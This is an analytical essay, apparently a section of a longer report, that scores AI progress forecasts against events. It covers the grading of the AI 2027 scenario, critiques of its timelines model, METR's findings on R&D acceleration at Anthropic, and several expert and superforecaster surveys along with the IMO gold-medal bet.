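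AI 2027's clearest miss was on SWE-bench. It predicted that scores would rise by 13 points, but they rose by 2.5, and the best score at the end of the year was still only 81%. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey were also too optimistic about this test. Flaws in the test may explain part of the miss. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading pointed out that OpenAI has since stopped treating the test as a good measure, because some of the problems are faulty and models had seen solutions in training. Faulty problems would lower scores and leaked solutions would raise them, so the true shortfall is hard to know.

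The verdict on compute is less certain than it looks in a table, because companies say little about their training runs. The graders' best guess was that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, before AI 2027 came out. But they could not rule out a larger one.

Progress was furthest behind on the speed-up of AI research, which the AI Futures Project scored at 17% of the predicted pace. One critic argued that this mattered more than the overall 65%, because everything that happens in 2027 in the story follows from AI speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure mostly reflected their overestimate of how much AI was already helping researchers when they wrote the story. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, then ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took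 longer on tasks when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. The forecasters lowered their estimate of the starting level, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was close to what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the story.

A hypothetical example shows why this produces such a low grade. Suppose the story had AI speeding up research by 10% in April 2025 and 20% in December, while the true figures were 2% and 11%. The true speed-up grew by nine points, close to the predicted ten. But the true figure for December was only just above the story's figure for April, so a grader who compares levels finds almost no progress. Kokotajlo thinks this grade is arguably too harsh. He is right if the question is how fast the speed-up is growing, but not if it is when the speed-up will be large enough to matter, because a process that starts lower has further to go.

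There was also little data. Apart from METR's trial, most of the evidence came from asking people how much faster they felt, and METR's trial is a reason to doubt such answers. In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project thought this implied much less than twice the speed for research as a whole, since researchers also wait for computing power to run experiments.

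### Why 65% and not 75% or 84%

AI 2027 contained 15 predictions that the graders could score numerically. Progress on these averaged 75% of the predicted pace, with a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged only 53%.

The graders therefore averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. They argued that compute should not make up nearly half the grade, because most of the uncertainty about timelines is about how capable AI will be with a given amount of compute, and other measures track capability directly. This seems right, and because it lowered their score, they are unlikely to have chosen this method to make themselves look good. Still, the same 15 results can give any figure from 58% to 84%, depending on how they are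 combined.

An earlier check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable. It found that every prediction timed for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about one month late. A one-month delay after four or five months means progress at roughly 0.8 times the predicted pace. It also cautioned that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

### The predictions without numbers

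Most of AI 2027's qualitative claims for 2025 were on pace. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a demonstration of booking a trip, and such agents did struggle to find users. Coding agents became more independent, and may have been slightly more reliable than in the scenario. Companies updated their models more often, and AI became a strong assistant to hackers.

AI 2027 was most clearly wrong about how far ahead the leading company would be. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, while the graders put the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less. A reader added that OpenBrain seemed to keep its best model to itself for months, whereas in early 2026 companies were releasing new coding models to the public perhaps a month after finishing them. The graders agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it.

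Some of the successes were weak evidence of foresight. AI 2027 described how developers give a model a list of principles and train it to follow them, but companies were already doing this in April 2025, and the graders admitted that it was an easy prediction. Other predictions were graded generously. The graders counted the claim about bioweapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to stricter safety levels. A reader objected that Anthropic had only said it could not rule out needing its stricter level, and that there was much less evidence that AI could take a novice all the way to a working weapon.

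On the graph that accompanied the story, Agent-1 could finish tasks of between a week and a month at 80% success. Another reader noticed that no system at the end of 2025 was anywhere near that, yet the graders marked most of the claims about what Agent-1 could do as correct. The graph turned out to be wrong, which may explain the mismatch. Probably at least part of the explanation is that "great at helping with AI research" is loose enough to fit systems of very different abilities.

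### Stretching the rest of the story

AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027 in the story, or from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those months become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months.

Counting from April 2025, this "takeoff" would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The other averages give rather different dates.

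| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the story) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.58 | April 2028 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project did not adopt the range of late 2027 to mid-2029 as its forecast because it expected growth in training compute and the human research workforce to slow, which would hold back progress until AI could do much of the research itself. To estimate the effect, the forecasters set their AI Futures Model, a quantitative model of AI progress, so that takeoff would fall in that range without the slowdown. When they restored the slowdown, takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design of computer hardware, which would make takeoff earlier.

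Even the adjusted range depends on AI 2027 being right about what happens after coding is automated. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) examines one later step, from an AI that codes better than any human to one that is also better at AI research as a whole. The forecasters thought this step would take people three or four years without AI's help and about 0.3 years with it. They reached the first figure by dividing the possibilities as follows.

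| Possibility | Chance | Years needed without AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| The superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or nearly | 15% | 0 |
| The missing skills take no more compute to train | 25% | 2 |
| The missing skills take more compute to train | 30% | 5 |
| The gap is a scientific problem, not an engineering one | 30% | 5 |

Lunt accepted the arithmetic but found no evidence for the probabilities or the numbers of years. He asked why solving a scientific problem should take five years rather than one month or a thousand years. The next step in the scenario would take people 19 years, which AI shortens to a few months, and Lunt thought those numbers were guesses too. The authors describe themselves as highly uncertain, but Lunt objected that 193 pages of supporting research made the guesses look better founded than they were.

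None of the 15 graded predictions tests these numbers. A grader can use progress in 2025 to judge how fast AI was approaching automated coding, but not how long the step after that will take.

### Two curves for the same data

The graders compared METR's measurements of time horizons with two predicted curves. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as on the graph that the AI Futures Project shared in 2025, but that graph contained an error, and its curve rose too quickly. The forecasters later took a typical run of their April 2025 model from among those in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, as it does in AI 2027. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in that run.

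The higher figure is the better test of what the forecasters' model implied. But readers in 2025 saw only the faulty graph, so critics who used it were judging a prediction the forecasters had published. A curve chosen after the event, even honestly, is also less impressive than one fixed beforehand. The forecasters added that a newer version of their model, had it existed in April 2025, would have given a pace between the two figures.

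The newer model makes this way of measuring progress look even less reliable. In a typical run of the old model that matched the story's dates, AI could complete tasks of about three working weeks at 80% success by the end of 2026. In the corresponding run of the new model, it could complete tasks of about a year. That milestone is roughly 17 times as demanding for the same story, so a grader at the end of 2026 could report with equal justification that AI was on schedule or far behind, depending on which model they used.

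### The trouble with the timelines model

A computational physicist read the code of the original timelines model in mid-2025 and published the most detailed criticism of the model. One part of the model extrapolated METR's time horizons to predict when AI would reach superhuman coding. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same amount of time, and about 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

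If the horizon starts at H₀, the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.5 months and a = 0.1, which makes the exponent about −6.6. When t reaches T/a, or 45 months, the term in brackets is zero and the horizon becomes infinite. This date does not depend on the starting horizon. Another reader changed the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for superhuman coding was still mid-2026.

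An approximation can break down eventually and still be useful for a few years, and the forecasters intended to use the curve only until AI reached the coding milestone. The more damaging criticism was that they had given little reason to choose this particular curve, and had treated the 10% as certain although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and accepted part of it. He allowed the 10% to vary in a new version, and agreed to drop one argument for superexponential growth that, if it worked at all, counted against it. He still disagreed with the critic on broader questions of method.

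The formula also shows how little the first year of data could reveal. These figures leave out any extra acceleration from AI doing research.

| Months after the start | Horizon with steady doublings | Horizon with shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |
| 21 | 6 hours | 16 hours |
| 33 | 40 hours | 1,500 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

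After nine months, about when the February grading stopped, the two curves differ by five minutes, and METR's measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish them. By month 33 they differ by a factor of nearly 40. A pace of 1.04 at the end of 2025 is therefore good evidence that horizons had been growing quickly, but almost no evidence for the part of the model that the physicist attacked.

The forecasters now partly share this view. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would, and people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially horizons should grow. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and have added a method based on revenue.

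### How the authors' dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published enough predicted dates for outsiders to follow how their views have changed. The table uses two milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers to do so. A superhuman AI researcher would make the company willing to dismiss all its human researchers too.

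| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | By the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI 2027 team's median dates had first moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo attributed this to better forecasting models and somewhat slower progress than he had expected. Reports at the time that the team had delayed its forecast were right about the medians, but the story had never used those dates.

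AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed most of the drift, moving both men's medians about a year and a half earlier. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) gives their reasons. METR's time horizons were doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half as the forecasters had assumed. Coding agents were also proving useful in practice, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of how capable an automated coder needs to be.

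The forecasting company FutureSearch had worked on the original timelines forecast and given the latest dates in it, with a median of 2032. It expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government interference to slow progress. A year later it moved its median to 2031, while the other forecasters were moving by a year and a half in a single quarter. It now found many events "scarily close" to the AI 2027 scenario. Like Agent-1 in the scenario, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become an expert hacker as a side effect of getting better at coding, and Anthropic let only about 40 organisations use it.

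The parallel with politics is weaker. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety while working closely with the government. In February 2026 the US defence secretary declared Anthropic itself a supply-chain risk because it would not drop certain limits on the use of its models, and a federal judge then blocked the order. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both. But a story with enough incidents will resemble some of the news, and FutureSearch concedes that it cannot measure how many details were right. It also noticed that China, which plays a major part in the story, had hardly featured in the year's events.

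Two of the measures in the February grading improved over the next few months. Lifland reported that revenue had moved further ahead of the story. He also judged that company valuations, which had been growing at less than half the story's pace, were close to the $1 trillion it gave for April 2026. Even so, in August Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as only slightly shorter than before.

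### The November revision

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The main finding, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that scores on Anthropic's own index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

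Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared this with the *AI 2027* story. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has sped progress up to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. They calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, so the story reaches the same acceleration in about April 2027. By the February method, 24 months of the story took 19 months of real time, a pace of about 1.26. Nine months earlier, they had given research speed-up the lowest grade of any measure.

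All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development significantly. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of that year. They used several methods to reach the first forecast.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
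| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point of a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but most rely on data from one company in one year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. Staff reports are especially weak evidence. Users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, and the forecasters accept that such claims may be too high.

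The earliest date in the table, February 2027, needs particular caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a chance of less than 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. To get the February date, the forecasters kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which were extreme ones. This is a sensible way to learn from the estimate if it is right. But METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3, and if the truth is near there, the forecasters kept the wrong runs. When they also required the model to match a smaller acceleration in May, the date moved later.

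On this measure, the same finding counts in favor of *AI 2027* and against the forecasters' most recent model, although the later work was more careful. Anyone who gives them credit for *AI 2027* should also count the later model, which lost them at least 4.6 bits on the log score if METR is correct.

Outsiders cannot check whether it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, changed his forecast less than the AI Futures Project did. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher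 in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought that many of the people changing their dates should have done so months earlier.

Published data from other companies look much less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that on real work inside AI companies, AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 2025 chart for *AI 2027* showed AI succeeding by now on tasks that take months, over 100 times as long. Naam acknowledges that the forecasters used METR's test tasks as their scale and warned that real work could be harder. A constant gap would matter little, since a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings, but Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

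Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to think that people were reading too much into them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026) argues that extra computing power for experiments, as opposed to training, could explain much of the acceleration. If so, the acceleration would continue only as long as the company kept buying more computing power. Tadepalli also pointed out that METR studied only AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate AI research, but expect the need to gather data in other fields to delay progress afterwards. Neither METR's report nor the grading of 2025 contains evidence on that, so the 35–65% forecast still depends on the part of the model that Lunt called guesswork.

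If 2027 ends without AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, the forecasters will score between 0.6 and 1.5 bits worse than a sceptic who had ruled it out, depending on the forecaster. Their forecasts for 2027 assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they are also campaigning for one. If they succeed, it may not be possible to score the forecasts.

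## Surveys and forecasting panels scored against events

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner chose what to predict, and their graders had to decide afterwards what counted as a prediction. Surveys avoid much of this problem because the organisers write the questions in advance and everyone answers the same ones, usually with probabilities. They also include people who would never write a scenario, such as ordinary AI researchers and professional forecasters. Enough of the questions have now been resolved to compare these groups, and some of the forecasters with the best general records have underestimated progress on tests of AI ability the most.

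### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The researchers estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the survey's median answers 6.5 years later. He allowed one of those years for a laboratory to do the work, so he graded what the researchers had expected within 5.5 years. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, compared with the roughly nine the researchers had expected.

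To calculate a Brier score, he needed a single probability for each milestone at 5.5 years. He used the researchers' most recent forecast point before then, so a task given a 10% chance of being achieved within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10%. His published verdicts give the following result.

| Probability after rounding | Milestones | Happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
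| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Brier score = (18 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 ≈ 0.21

About 70% of the penalty comes from six milestones that happened after the researchers had called them unlikely: turning a photograph into a video, transcribing speech, writing Python code, answering two kinds of difficult question, and explaining the moves in a game. The four 50% forecasts that failed were for three kinds of video game and folding laundry. The researchers expected slower progress than occurred in language and code and faster progress in games and robots, and the two errors roughly cancelled out in the total.

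Levermore worried that his rounding treated the researchers unfairly, but it made little difference. Drawing straight lines between their three points gives a score of about 0.22. A more serious problem is that 0.21 is unimpressive, since giving every milestone the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would also have scored about 0.22. Shuffling the researchers' forecasts at random among the milestones gives about 0.27 on average, so they did know something about which tasks would come first, but not enough to clearly beat the flat forecast.

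Levermore first published a score of 0.19. He raised it two days later, after a commenter disputed several verdicts and he changed two. He had counted the game Starcraft as won by AI, but the best AI had beaten 99.8% of players, not the very top ones. He had also ruled that AI could not explain its moves in a game, and the commenter persuaded him that ChatGPT could. The whole increase came from the second change, because the Starcraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever the verdict.

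Another disputed milestone was writing an essay that would get high marks in a school history class. Several readers thought ChatGPT had obviously reached it, but a commenter on Levermore's post reported that a history teacher had given a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution 5 out of 9. Counting the milestone as reached would have raised the score again, to 0.24.

Levermore recalculated the score as if the researchers had expected every milestone earlier or later than they did. The score is not robust enough to show whether they generally expected milestones too late.

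| Imagined change to the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |

He took this as slight evidence that the researchers had predicted the overall speed of progress about right. But the smaller shifts change the score by only 0.03 or 0.04, and a single verdict can change it by 0.025. He also counted only what laboratories had publicly done, although the survey asked what they could do. The researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating people at Angry Birds within six years, and the main reason it hasn't is probably that no laboratory has seriously tried. A grader who knew what was feasible would count more milestones as reached and might well conclude that the researchers' forecasts were too slow.

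Respondents to the 2022 edition of the survey look worse than those from 2016. The commenter who disputed the verdicts also noted that the 2022 respondents expected AI to take about five years to reach several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and at least one that AI had already reached. Levermore agreed that they seemed poorly informed about recent progress. The decent result for 2016 may therefore be partly due to luck.

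### A year of forecasts from people with short timelines

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey that began in late 2024 and asked what would happen by the end of 2025. It recruited most of its 421 respondents through X and its own newsletter, so they were not a representative sample of any wider group. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. One would expect such a group to overestimate a single year's progress.

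| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
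| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast was about seven points too low on average, so even this group did not overestimate progress overall. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced a model that scored 24% soon after the survey opened, and later respondents could use that result.

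Epoch AI looked for the causes of two of these errors. Respondents who explained their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified pointed out that companies trained their models to do well on it, and that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and finds it slightly puzzling that scores fell short of the forecasts. For Cybench, many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Because this mistake was about how companies would behave, it is weak evidence of how well the respondents understood AI.

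Respondents did worse on questions about danger. OpenAI rated its models' risks as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise by one level. The median respondent gave this a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model could give much help with these weapons to someone with only basic training. All three ratings rose, and the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before that question could be scored.

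The most striking miss was on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an old number for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which from the correct starting figure gives about $22 billion, still more than a quarter below the actual result.

Ajeya Cotra finished third in the survey and made similar errors. She found on review that she had overestimated most of the test scores but underestimated revenue, which she had expected to be only about $17 billion. She noted that this was the opposite of the conventional view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate usefulness. For December 2026 she forecast revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies. That may well be too low again, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $105 billion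 by August.

Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence about short timelines in general, because most of the later group expected HLMI in the 2030s, which is still a short timeline.

It also shows that people can forecast test scores well and still hold different views about AGI. People with shorter timelines did tend to predict higher scores, but the two need not go together. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Erdil, whose timelines are much longer. A crucial difference between them is how much they think a rise in test scores means, so two such people could make identical forecasts for 2025 and still be decades apart on AGI.

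### Superforecasters were slower than AI experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that have since come due, four of which concerned tests of AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. Domain experts are people forecasting in their own field.

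| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Domain experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY, reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress in all four forecasts, the superforecasters by much more. The gaps between the groups add up to 6 bits, which would mean odds of 64 to 1 in favour of the domain experts if the four results were independent. All four depend on the same improvement in language models, so the evidence is considerably weaker than that.

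An earlier experiment, run by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The superforecasters, who came from the forecasting site Hypermind, were the furthest off. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on the site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Knowledge of machine learning seems to have helped forecasters anticipate the improvement.

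The tournament's domain experts were more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes and the domain experts 0.60 million.

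Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group could not beat two very simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change helps forecasters on such questions, but it made their forecasts of AI test results in these years less accurate.

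### One gold medal and five forecasts

The Olympiad result is useful for scoring forecasts because several people had given probabilities for nearly the same event years earlier. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems over two days. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six, just enough for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's account of its test, in which the model had two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet access.

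Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had argued about this possibility in November 2021. Christiano set out their forecasts a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as 16% when Yudkowsky did not revise it. Both men left out a rule requiring the AI's developers to publish its code before the contest, which Yudkowsky thought was irrelevant to what AI could do.

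| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Log score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | −5.4 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | −3.6 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | −3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | −2.6 |
| An early price on the Manifold market | 40% | 0.36 | −1.3 |

Yudkowsky scored exactly one bit better than Christiano and 2.8 bits better than the superforecasters, which means he gave the actual outcome about seven times the probability that the superforecasters did. But he still forecast that AI would probably fail, and all four of the named forecasters and groups would have scored better with a forecast of 50%.

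Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, had the best score. The score deserves some caution because one trader had just pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, and another trader thought the market behaved oddly at first. In Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano later said he would accept a credible public announcement about an AI built before 15 July 2025, and he confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

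Christiano had also written down in advance what a gold medal would do to his other beliefs. His chance of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, which doubles the odds. Since he gave gold only an 8% chance, his beliefs would be consistent only if failure lowered the 25% very slightly:

0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x, so x ≈ 0.24

A failure would therefore have barely changed his probability, while a success would have raised it by 15 percentage points. Few forecasters say beforehand how much a result should change their minds, and doing so makes later excuses much harder.

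Christiano was more doubtful about what the bet would show about the forecasters. It tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, where there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky had settled on it partly because they could not find a cleaner disagreement on questions more relevant to their views. Christiano first suggested that someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky's views twice as much weight as his own. A commenter thought an increase of about 5% was more reasonable, and Christiano agreed that readers could reasonably change their views very little.

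The medal also depended on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the contest usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had one. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was among the three hardest since 2000 on a scale devised by the American team's coach. If one of the five had been a typical hard problem, the same models might have missed gold, and Christiano would then have won the bet. Epoch AI found the models' reliability more impressive, because they had one attempt at each proof and left no logical gaps in the five they solved.

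Christiano had anticipated that an AI with four yearly attempts might well get one easy set of problems, so he separately forecast a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. In 2025, both companies' models failed to solve the hardest problem, which was the sixth. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got a perfect score on all six problems a year later.

### Ranges that were too narrow

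Christiano wrote that if AI won gold, it would suggest that his error bars were too narrow in general. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for this fault in readers of his website without waiting for outcomes. He asked them for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each as a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that readers were overconfident on every forecasting question, both those who expected AGI soon and those who expected the technology to fizzle out. One question was what share of human entrants the best AI would beat in a well-known programming contest. Anyone unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but most people gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer can fall inside more than half of them.

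Overconfidence is a different fault from underestimating the speed of progress, although the two can occur together. Steinhardt's forecasters had the wrong central estimate, and they also gave faster progress so little probability that the real results fell in the far tail of their distributions. A forecaster with the same central estimate and a wider range would have scored much better. Carlini's readers volunteered, so they may not be typical. His method shows that many of them must be wrong, but it cannot show which side.

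### A panel that expects AGI in 2050

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median year as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047.

AGI here means a system on sale to customers that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. If it fell short in just one occupation, that would be enough to delay the date.

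The year is also conditional. The institute first asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it does. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough unconditional forecast.

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

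So the experts' overall median is nearer the late 2050s than 2050. The question is also about what panel members will say, which may differ from whether AGI exists. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct an earlier result from the same panel because of an error over a question framed this way.

The panel and the AI Digest respondents disagree about AI itself, and their different definitions do not explain why the panel's date is so much later. The respondents were forecasting HLMI, which is in most ways the harder target because it covers every task, apparently including physical ones, and must be cheaper than human labour. Half of them still expected it by 2030.

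One of the panel's short-term forecasts already looks slow. When the record was 1.5 hours, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would report by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May 2026, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, while METR's recent measurements showed it doubling about every four.

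Surprising results on METR's tasks give the panel a reason to move its AGI date earlier, but they don't show how far. Shortening the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 to four-sevenths of their length would move the date to about 2040, but this correction works only if slow growth in time horizons is the whole reason the panel expects a long wait. Many of its members may think, as Erdil does, that AI can keep improving on tests without coming much closer to replacing professionals.

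Panel members have come to expect more from AI. In 2025 the institute asked some of them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity. Nine months later the superforecasters' average had risen from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much as the experts' average rose. The superforecasters had underestimated AI more, so one would expect their average to rise more.

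The 2022 tournament provides the most direct evidence on whether short-term accuracy helps to settle long-term disputes. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their views about dangers to humanity by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Adopting the views of the most accurate participants would therefore not favour either side, though nobody can yet check whether good short-term forecasters are better at long-term forecasts. The comparison concerned risk rather than AGI dates, and AI tests were only a small part of it.

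In 2030, the tournament's organisers will resolve a more relevant question by checking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the domain experts, only five of whom answered, gave it 9%. If he has said so by then, the experts will gain 3.2 bits on the superforecasters. If he hasn't, they will lose 0.12 bits.

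## A forecasting model examined after the fact, and the dispute over who was nearer

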